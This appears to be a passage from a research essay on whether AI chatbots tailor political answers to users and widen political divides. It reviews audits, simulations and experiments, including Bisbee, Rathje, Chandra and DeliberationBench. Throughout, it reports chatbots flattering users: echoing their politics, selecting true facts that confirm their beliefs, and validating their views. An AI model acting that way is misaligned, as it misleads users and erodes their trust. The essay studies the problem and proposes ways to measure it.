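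Recommendations differed more obviously. Grok suggested books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive character, while two thirds of ChatGPT's suggestions of George Orwell went to the populist one. Restaurant recommendations also varied. The progressive character received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health food, about twice an equal share. A user who followed such reading lists for years would read mostly books from one side, though any single list may look unremarkable.

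### Why the two audits are so far apart

Bisbee and colleagues say their simulated users express political views more clearly and consistently than most people do, so they describe their estimates as "a ceiling rather than a floor" for ordinary use.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this clarity matters. The researchers had 38 American students use a chatbot for whatever they liked for two weeks, at about 90 queries per person. They then generated explanations of political topics with and without each student's chat history, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views.

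From these histories, GPT-4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. When a model got a student's politics right, its explanations reflected the student's view more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but there was no such increase otherwise. Many of the Princeton participants had presumably used ChatGPT mainly for recipes, homework or code. Their histories would then have contained little politics for the answers to lean towards, which would pull the average down.

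The length of the exchange probably matters a little too. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots' text grew more similar to the user's with each round. But the increase was only 0.0016 per round on a measure that was mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, and much of it came from the populist right-wing character, who began furthest from the chatbot. Most of the similarity was there almost from the start. The user's aim may matter more than the number of rounds. Someone who asks ChatGPT where the Ohio candidates stand on corruption, for example, isn't pressing it to concede anything.

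According to the abstract, pandering was also strongest with the extreme characters. The centrist character's conversations ended in agreement between 55% and 76% of the time, depending on tone. Many real users are closer to the centrist than to either activist.

The model's age could also explain some of the gap. Bisbee and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and ChatGPT almost certainly used a newer model by November 2026. When Jain and colleagues gave models a memory profile of a user and asked for personal advice, overly agreeable replies became 45% more common with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% more common with Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. A result for one model may not hold for another, even one from the same company.

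Both audits can be checked against records of real conversations. Bisbee and colleagues examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. They scored the user's and the chatbot's wording from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). They excluded requests for a particular point of view, such as a persuasive essay. The chatbot's score rose by 0.32 for each one-point rise in the user's score. The chatbot's wording would therefore differ by about 0.64 points, out of a possible 2, between a user who used only liberal terms and one who used only conservative terms.

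The link was stronger, at 0.42, across different conversations by the same person. This suggests that the chatbot was echoing the wording of each conversation rather than responding to a stable profile of the user. That puts the result somewhere between readings B and C. The answer favours one side, but which side depends on how the question is worded, so the same user could get an answer favouring the other side next time by wording it differently.

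No one has yet varied these factors one at a time. Researchers could do so by asking the same model the Princeton questions before and after a political argument, with real users whose views are known.

### A chatbot that starts on the other side

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 American adults and measured both sides of the conversation. Each person gave an opinion on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. One group then read a fixed statement of the opposing view. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against them. For half of the debaters, the researchers also gave the chatbot their age, occupation, self-description and written opinion on the topic.

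On a five-point scale, the chatbot's position changed by an average of 1.19 points without the personal information and 1.48 points with it. The positions of the people in those groups changed by 0.87 and 0.93 points. Those of people who had only read the statement changed by 0.75 points, so talking to the chatbot added little, and the difference was not statistically significant. These averages count movement in either direction, so they also include people who just answered a little differently the second time.

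The researchers conclude that personalisation amplified the chatbot's movement. But with just over 80 people in each group, chance could fairly easily produce the gap between 1.19 and 1.48.

The researchers started the chatbot at the opposite end from the user, and on average it moved towards neutral without crossing to the user's side. Users who had at first read only opposing arguments therefore ended up reading a more balanced answer. The study shows that GPT-4o changes its position under pressure, but an assistant that starts with a balanced answer might not do so in the same way. The chatbot's shifts also became rarer as the conversation went on, which suggests that it would not keep moving for as long as the user kept arguing.

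Users' perceptions are more worrying for reading B. They noticed the gap between their views and the chatbot's narrowing, but greatly underestimated by how much. They also didn't find the personalised version more sycophantic, rating it 4.4 out of 9 against 4.6 for the standard one. If people don't notice how far a chatbot moves towards their views over ten minutes, they are unlikely to notice a difference of a sixth of a point in the slant of a single answer.

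### Questions on which the answer hardly changes

On some subjects, the user's politics made almost no difference to the answers. When Bisbee and colleagues' characters asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whatever the character's politics. It also blamed human activity for global warming nearly every time, for every character. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found little difference between the answers their accounts received about the effects of climate change or recent scientific news, even though one account had stored a concern about vaccines.

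Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on how much room a chatbot has to hedge. A chatbot can mention concerns about illegal voting and still be accurate, but hedging on vaccine safety risks spreading medical misinformation, which companies have strong reasons to prevent. If so, tailoring should be greatest on questions where reasonable answers can differ in emphasis, including most policy questions.

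When users get the same answer, any divergence between them has to come from how they read it or from what else they ask, which leaves readings A and C. Vaccine safety is an imperfect example of reading A, because an accurate answer takes a side instead of giving both sides equal space. The typical Princeton answer is a better example. Its slant depended so little on memory that a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would usually have got much the same answer.

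## Can balanced answers add up to a one-sided picture?

A series of answers can give a one-sided picture even if each answer is balanced. A series is balanced if everything the user reads about a topic, taken together, meets the same standard as a single balanced answer. It can lean because of the questions the user asks, how she words them, which true facts the assistant picks, or small differences in emphasis that always favour the same side. Experiments have found that one-sided questions change what people believe, though the effect of a single question on a typical user is probably small. The political balance tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published would miss most of this, because they grade one answer, or one pair of answers, at a time.

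### A month of answers about rent control

Suppose rent control has four main effects, and its supporters and opponents disagree about the size of each. The invented figures below show what each effect is worth per month to an average household. A balanced answer about one effect presents both estimates fairly, and a reader who trusts them equally settles on the midpoint.

| Effect | Supporters' estimate | Opponents' estimate | Midpoint |
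|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rents for existing tenants | +$90 | +$50 | +$70 |
| Fewer forced moves | +$40 | +$20 | +$30 |
| Less new housing | −$30 | −$70 | −$50 |
| Worse maintenance | −$30 | −$70 | −$50 |
| Total | +$70 | −$70 | $0 |

Maya supports rent control and Tom opposes it. Each asks an assistant 20 questions over a month. Maya asks only about rents and forced moves, and Tom asks only about new housing and maintenance. Every answer gives both estimates in the same tone and at the same length, so a rater judges all 40 to be balanced. By the end of the month, Maya thinks rent control is worth $100 to the average household, and Tom thinks it costs the average household $100. Someone who had asked about all four effects would think they cancel out.

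Maya and Tom are now $200 apart, while the partisans whose estimates they read are only $140 apart, because the partisans count all four effects. Neither user judged the evidence unfairly, and the assistant had no information about either of them, so this is a pure case of reading C.

Real users would usually know something about the effects they didn't ask about. If Maya and Tom had each counted those effects at half their size, they would have ended up at +$50 and −$50.

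Small differences in emphasis can tilt a stream of answers toward one side even when both users ask identical questions, as in reading B. Suppose an answer counts as balanced if neither side gets more than 60% of the words, and Maya's side gets 55% of the words in the answers she receives. Over 20 answers of 300 words, she reads 3,300 words for rent control and 2,700 against, a difference equal to two answers.

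If the split normally varies by about six percentage points from one answer to the next, a single answer at 55% is not unusual. But the average of 20 answers should fall within about three points of 50%, so an average of 55% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### How one-sided are people's questions?

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly on search engines and partly on chatbots. In the narrow search effect, as the paper defines it, people's beliefs shape their search terms, the search tool returns results that closely match those terms, and people then change their minds less than they would have after seeing broader results.

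In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as nuclear energy and crime, then wrote search terms to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms leaned neither way, and the share that did lean ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

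The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had picked their search terms to confirm their beliefs, so most one-sided questions are probably unintentional.

To test chatbots, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side. The one about caffeine's health benefits, for example, added that too much can cause insomnia and nervousness. Even so, opposite queries left people about half a standard deviation apart on nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices. With Google results, the gap had been much larger for nuclear energy (1.39 standard deviations), smaller for crime (0.29) and about the same for petrol prices.

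The study shows that briefly mentioning the other side is not enough to cancel out a one-sided question. But an answer about benefits that ends with a warning is not balanced, so the study does not test Maya and Tom's situation, in which each answer is fully balanced on the question they asked.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of the effect in ordinary use. About 17% of the search terms on nuclear energy leaned one way. Even if all of them had matched the person's own view, a gap of half a standard deviation between opposite queries would put the two camps only about 0.09 standard deviations further apart than if everyone had asked a neutral question. This effect of a single question could grow with repetition if each answer brings new arguments and people remember them, as in the model where arguments add up.

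### Slower convergence

Leung and Urminsky also tested the whole chain at once, with 751 people who looked up the health effects of caffeine on Google. Half used their own search terms, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". For every point by which two people had disagreed before searching, they disagreed afterwards by an average of 0.64 points if they had used their own terms, and 0.55 with the broad search.

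Disagreement shrank in both groups. Some of the shrinkage is regression to the mean, but the difference between the groups comes from what people read. Narrow searching slowed convergence in this study but did not cause divergence. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only about 0.05 of the 0.64 link between their old and new beliefs.

An earlier experiment, *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, found that searching online reduced belief in a piece of misinformation on average, whatever goal the researchers gave participants. Belief fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support for it. But searching also made people feel more negative towards South Korea and Koreans living in Japan.

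Leung and Urminsky chose topics on which people can change their minds fairly easily, and they caution that the effect may not extend to strongly held views. On a polarised topic, people might ask more one-sided questions but respond less to the answers.

### Giving people more than they asked for

Asking more questions does not seem to fix the problem. When people in Leung and Urminsky's study were prompted to search a second time about caffeine, their final beliefs followed their original ones at least as closely as after a single search. It helped more to ask people, before they searched, to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. The result resembles Lord and colleagues' 1984 finding that considering the opposite reduces bias.

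The researchers then tested two versions of the chatbot with 793 people, who each wrote their own question about how age affects mental abilities. One version was designed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both kept to about 250 words. People who got the broader answers ended up with a view of ageing about 0.6 points more positive than the other group's, and they found the answers just as useful and relevant.

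This suggests that an assistant could tell Maya about new housing without annoying her. It does not prove that broader answers prevent divergence, because an average can rise without the two sides getting any closer. Microsoft's Bing search engine was already broadening queries, though inconsistently. For example, it rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. Leung and Urminsky still found the narrow search effect with Bing for searches about caffeine.

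### Habits of wording and emphasis

Someone who asks about every side of a topic may still use the same loaded words each time. *Framing the Narrative* showed that such wording matters, and it also cites a 2025 study by Kaur in which supplying political arguments moved models' responses towards the user's stance. A person who always writes "death tax" gives the model that cue in every conversation, so its answers can lean the same way for months even with memory switched off.

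The differences may be too small to notice in any one answer. In the answers that Karadal and Keküllüoğlu collected, ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican accounts, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic ones. But a user who reads hundreds of answers like those given to the Republican accounts might come to think that most political questions are about local control.

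*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several points of view, argues that small nudges of this kind can add up to considerable influence. That is plausible, but no one has measured how hundreds of slightly different answers affect readers.

### When every fact is true

An assistant can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, so biased assimilation plays no part. Each round of the conversation goes as follows.

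1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says they are.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot tells her one of the facts.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot picks the fact that better supports the opinion the user has just voiced. If both facts count against that opinion, it still has to report one of them.

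Suppose vaccines are safe but the user is almost certain that they are not. An impartial chatbot still gives her evidence of safety 60% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot gives it only when both facts favour safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. So 64% of the facts she hears support her false belief, although all of them are true. By the same reasoning, a user who is almost certain that vaccines are safe hears supporting evidence 84% of the time.

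Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Hardly any did with the impartial chatbot. Significantly more did with the truthful sycophant, even when it picked the more flattering fact in only 10% of rounds, and the number rose as the chatbot became more sycophantic. A chatbot that could also invent facts misled even more users, and half of them ended up certain of the falsehood when it flattered them in every round.

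The rates for a truthful chatbot can be calculated exactly if the conversation can go on indefinitely. Each fact multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so she has to hear 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones to become 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)^12, or 0.8%. With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance of hearing a misleading fact changes with her belief, but the calculation is otherwise similar.

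| How often the chatbot picks the more flattering fact | Users who eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| Never (impartial) | 0.8% |
| In 10% of rounds | 1.3% |
| In 50% of rounds | 6% |
| In every round | 15% |

Stopping after 100 rounds, as Chandra and colleagues did, makes these rates somewhat lower.

They also simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. She was much less likely to become certain of the falsehood, but a truthful chatbot still raised the risk if it flattered her in at least 20% of rounds. The truthful chatbot misled her more often than one that invented facts, probably because it is harder to detect when true facts have been chosen selectively.

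Each reply in the simulation contains one fact, which usually favours the user's side, so the replies are not balanced. If the chatbot always gave one equally strong fact for each side, the two would cancel out (1.5 × 1/1.5 = 1) and the user would stay at 50%. The simulation therefore bears on balanced answers only if the selection is subtler. For example, a chatbot might give each side one fact and the same number of words, but choose a strong fact for the user's side (worth 1.5) and a slightly weaker one for the other (worth 1.25). Each reply would pass a rater who checked only space and tone, but it would multiply the user's odds by 1.2, and 26 such replies would take her from 50% to 99%.

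### Guessing the rule

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested selection on people. They recruited 557 participants to play a version of a game the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another three numbers, and they guessed again. There were three rounds.

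The rule was that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". If the chatbot then shows them 8, 10 and 12, the guess looks right. Batista and Griffiths gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. The table shows how many of the 504 people who made a final guess found the rule.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule |
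|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions on numbers, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

People using GPT-5.1 with no special instructions found the rule about as rarely as people using a version told to confirm their guesses. People given the random list were five times as likely to find it. But on a scale from 0 to 100, people's confidence rose by 5 points with the default chatbot and fell by 57 with the random list.

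Contradicting people's guesses worked only about half as well as showing them random examples. One possible reason is that a sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "each number is two more than the last" but still suggests that the numbers must be evenly spaced. An assistant that always argued against its user might have a similar weakness, because its choice of material would still depend on what the user thinks.

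Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that if a chatbot gives careful reasoners evidence that fits their guesses, each becomes surer of their guess while the average belief across all of them stays the same. On a political question, supporters and opponents would move apart without any change in average opinion.

But the game had no opposing camps, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Nobody received a balanced answer either, because a random list of examples doesn't give two sides equal space. Like the vaccine simulation, the experiment is only partly relevant to the claim. It shows that a chatbot can select misleading examples without being told to, but not that it does so within answers that look balanced.

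### How companies test for political balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model grades each reply separately, from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
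- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little or no bias in replies to neutral or mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in replies to charged ones, especially liberal ones. It also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies must be higher.

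The test doesn't penalise one-sided coverage if the user asked for one side. One of OpenAI's mildly conservative examples is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" A grader could reasonably pass a reply that lists costs, and do the same for replies to 20 similar questions from the same person.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each side. A separate copy of Claude then judges whether the two replies have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

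This method can reveal that a model helps one side more than the other. But Maya would send only one prompt from each pair and Tom would send the other, so a model could get full marks by writing them equally good one-sided essays. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so most often, but in only 46% of replies. Many of the prompts asked for persuasion or jokes, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it shows that a model can be even-handed across a pair without each reply being balanced.

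Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers only one reply to one short prompt at a time, but it has continued to use this format. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The card also includes election tests with longer conversations, but these check whether Claude properly handles potentially harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive phone call about polling places, not whether its political information leans to one side over time.

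Some academic tests cover several turns of conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a simulated user talks to a model for five turns and adapts to its replies, but the verdict depends on the last reply. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) measures the share of biased replies at every turn, which would be zero throughout Maya's month.

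### A test that compares whole histories

To detect a lopsided stream, researchers would have to compare everything that people with opposite views read over a period. They could recruit many pairs like Maya and Tom, matched on age, location and how much they use the assistant, and collect their political conversations for a month. The audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy showed that researchers can collect answers from real accounts with memory on.

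Before the month began, a panel with members from both sides would list the main considerations on each topic, such as the four effects of rent control. Researchers would then record how often, and how confidently, the answers each user received covered each consideration. Users who agree also ask different questions, so the useful measure is how much more the answers differ between opponents than between users who agree. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models give different demographic groups the same facts, could be a starting point.

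Researchers could find out where the lean comes from by running each person's questions through the other's account. Suppose they score the answers from −3 (against rent control) to +3 (for it) and get these hypothetical averages.

| | Maya's account | Tom's account |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's questions | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Tom's questions | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The answers Maya and Tom received are 1 point apart. Switching accounts changes the score by 0.2 points, which is the effect of the assistant tailoring answers to what it has stored, while switching questions changes it by 0.8 points. Asking the same questions in neutral words would show how much of that 0.8 comes from wording and how much from the choice of topic.

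Follow-up questions complicate this, because Maya might not have asked her second question if the first answer had been different. Researchers could have a simulated user write new follow-ups as the conversation develops. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) did this to test for social stereotypes and found bias that appeared only late in a conversation, or disappeared and came back. A fixed list of questions can miss these patterns.

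AI models would probably have to do most of the scoring, and a long history could distort their judgement. *AMEL* (2026) found that five turns of skewed history shifted models' judgements about as much as fifty did. It would be safer to have the model score each answer in a new session, mixed in with other people's answers, and then add up the scores.

The test would also need many users. Researchers would need about 400 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a lean as small as the Princeton audit's, about 0.2 standard deviations between the parties. They would need more if answers from the same account resemble one another. With only 20 answers each from Maya and Tom, researchers could reliably detect only a lean of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

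A one-sided conversation history is not always a problem or the assistant's fault. If Maya is about to lose her flat, she needs to know about evictions, and a paragraph on housing construction in every answer would waste her time. But if she is deciding how to vote on rent control, the assistant could mention once that her questions have covered only two of rent control's four main effects.

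## Do conversations with an assistant make political views more extreme?

In most experiments so far, chatbots that researchers told to argue with users have made the users' political views slightly more moderate. In the main experiments on agreement, chatbots told to validate users made their views slightly more extreme. Ordinary chatbots, which come closer to giving balanced answers, have had no clear effect, though one large experiment found a hint that opinions spread out after people talked to ordinary chatbots. Few of these experiments test biased assimilation directly, because each participant had a different conversation and so saw different evidence.

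### Validating, disagreeing and ordinary chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o:

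- an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, which discussed gun control
- a validating chatbot, told to affirm the participant's view of gun control
- a disagreeing chatbot, told to question that view and introduce other perspectives
- a control chatbot, which talked about owning cats and dogs

Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. Comparing these ratings measures the change in their views directly, and the conversation about pets shows how much their answers would have changed anyway.

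According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the validating chatbot increased the extremity of people's views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets. It also made people less certain.

The two effects on extremity are nearly the same size. If both are relative to the control group, a conversation that was half validating and half disagreeing might make people's views more extreme by about 0.2 points, half the difference in size between the two effects. Strong biased assimilation predicts a larger imbalance, because arguments people like should affect them much more. But the margin of error is wide. People with extreme views also had little room to become more extreme, and most had probably heard their own side's arguments before, so there could be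 some bias despite the similar figures.

Rathje and colleagues expected short chats with the ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o, to make real people's views more extreme too, but the chats had no significant effect. In long arguments, the same model ended up agreeing with most of Bisbee and colleagues' simulated partisans.

The ordinary chatbot comes closest of the four to giving balanced answers, so this result counts against a large polarising effect. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because each group had only about 270 people and the experiment could easily have missed an increase of a point or less. Participants also wrote their own messages, so some may have asked one-sided questions and others may have received answers that favoured their views.

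Extremity is an imperfect substitute for the gap between camps. It usually means distance from the middle of the scale, so someone who moves from 60 to 40 out of 100 is just as extreme as before, even though she has changed sides. If half the participants become more extreme and the other half become less extreme by the same amount, average extremity stays the same.

### Facts matter more than flattery

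A validating chatbot tells users that they are right and gives them facts that support their view. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviours in their third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the validating and disagreeing chatbots gave facts, while others only agreed or disagreed.

People who had talked to a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them.

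This comparison is between validating and disagreeing chatbots, so it can't show how much of the difference came from one side's facts making people more extreme and how much from the other side's facts making them more moderate. The experiment also didn't include an ordinary chatbot. But it suggests that an assistant could be warm towards its users without making them more extreme, as long as it gave them facts from both sides.

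The result is also relevant to the two models of repeated use. If people average views, a chatbot that shares an unbiased person's view does not change it, but if arguments add up, the chatbot's facts make that view more extreme. The third experiment fits the adding model better, although averaging could produce the same result if the chatbot took a more extreme position than its user.

One-sided information may also explain what happens in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In an earlier version of the paper, summarised by Iyer, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.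 The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

If two flatmates who had fallen out both consulted such a chatbot, each might become more convinced that the other should apologise. But this result is about one-sided answers, so it doesn't show how a balanced account of the quarrel would affect them.

### When an agreeing chatbot seemed to make no difference

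Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, got a different result. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person's other two topics served as a comparison.

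In the first trial, 584 people used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and 563 used a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by similar amounts. Doing research had an estimated effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this by 0.02. The margin of error on that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

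Another 1,711 people used GPT-4o with either its default instructions, instructions to support what they already believed, or instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side. The special instructions made no detectable difference to people's factual beliefs or political opinions.

This conflicts less with Rathje and colleagues' results than it seems to. The main question was whether people believed true or false statements, and a chatbot has less opportunity to flatter someone who is checking facts. The researchers also measured political opinions, but reported average agreement with progressive and conservative statements. If a validating chatbot makes progressives more progressive and conservatives more conservative, these shifts can cancel out in those averages.

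Luettgau and colleagues included a measure they called "extremism", but it recorded only whether people crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Someone who went from mild to strong support for a policy would have counted as unchanged. They also put the dividing line at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the neutral answer, 4, counted as agreement. Their trials provide good evidence that chatbots can inform people about as well as search engines do, but little evidence about polarisation.

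### Six ordinary chatbots and 65 policies

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives a better test because it used ordinary chatbots and a larger sample. It recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each of them one of 12 topics, such as tax reform, ranked-choice voting or how chatbots should behave. Participants rated their support for several proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, before and after talking to a chatbot.

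The chatbot was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic with it, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked about travel. The researchers asked participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and did not tell the chatbot to persuade them.

Hewitt and colleagues asked whether chatbots influence people in the same way as deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Earlier polls had covered the same 65 proposals, and talking to a chatbot tended to move average support for a proposal in the same direction as the polls had. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversations must have mattered.

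But the chatbots did not bring people together as the polls had.

| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | After deliberative polls | After talking to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Spread of views (standard deviation), political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |

The spread of views on proposals about chatbots rose by 0.10, a statistically significant increase from before the conversations. The difference from the travel group was not statistically significant, though it came close (p = 0.07). The change of 0.03 in the gap between the parties could easily be due to chance.

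A wider spread with no wider gap looks like the invented example of the city-centre charge, in which the outer two users moved further out and the inner two moved in. But Hewitt and colleagues compared political parties, not supporters and opponents of a proposal. Half of their topics were about chatbots, and Democrats and Republicans may disagree little about, say, how predictable a chatbot's replies should be. If supporters and opponents of predictable replies in both parties became surer of their views, the spread would grow while the gap between the parties stayed the same.

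The gap between supporters and opponents could therefore have widened without showing up in the party comparison. Suppose the two camps are the same size and start 4 points apart, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across everyone. If the spread within each camp stays the same, a rise of 0.1 in the overall standard deviation means the gap has grown by about 0.25 points. That would be a small divergence from one conversation, but the pessimistic case is that small effects like this add up.

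Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could sort participants by their first answers to check this. They would have to compare the result with the travel group's, to allow for regression to the mean.

Even if the gap did widen, biased assimilation would be only one possible cause. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear (reading B), but they did not test this. Participants could also edit the suggested opening message and steer the conversation, so one-sided questions (reading C) might be responsible too.

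The choice of model made little difference to how views changed, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than the other models. 44% of those who discussed political proposals said the conversation had changed their views, but their answers moved by an average of only 0.94 points in either direction. Some of that movement is people answering slightly differently the second time.

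### Chatbots that argue back

Most of the evidence suggests that a chatbot that argues against people's political views does not make those views more extreme. We would expect it to if unwelcome evidence strengthened the views people already held.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) showed people several kinds of AI-written argument against their views and compared the results with a control group's. Every kind shifted attitudes towards the opposing argument, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). Personalised messages and interactive conversations worked no better than one generic message. Similarly, in debates run by Jiang and colleagues, arguing with a chatbot changed people's positions barely more than reading a fixed statement did.

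*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) describes two experiments with a total of 1,035 participants. It found that participants' most polarised political views became more moderate after chatbots opposed them.

In the smaller experiment by Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 people prepared for an online discussion about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. They first talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that opposed their arguments, supported them, or answered each one with an argument for and an argument against. The researchers recorded whether people's stance (for, against or unclear) had changed by the end.

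| Chatbot | People | Changed stance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% |
| Supporting | 27 | 33% |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more stances than the balanced one. The paper is inconsistent about whether the opposing chatbot also changed significantly more stances than the supporting one. Sixteen people changed their stance with the opposing chatbot and 9 with the supporting one, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

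Surprisingly, a third of people changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they had said. This suggests that many had no firm opinion, or that having to explain their view made some of them reconsider it. Without a group that talked about something else, we can't tell how many would have changed anyway. The measure also misses hardening, because someone who went from mildly to strongly in favour would count as unchanged. So even the balanced version doesn't test attitude polarisation.

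In the discussion that followed, each person talked with a member of the research team who disagreed with them. Those who had talked to the supporting chatbot expressed agreement with this partner in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. A chatbot that reinforces someone's opinion may therefore not make them more hostile to people who disagree, at least in the first ten minutes afterwards.

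There is some evidence of backlash. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a particular political standpoint. The chatbots changed attitudes overall, but the conversations suggested that some people with more extreme views became entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers describe this finding as exploratory. It is based on what people wrote, and someone can argue fiercely and still change their mind a little.

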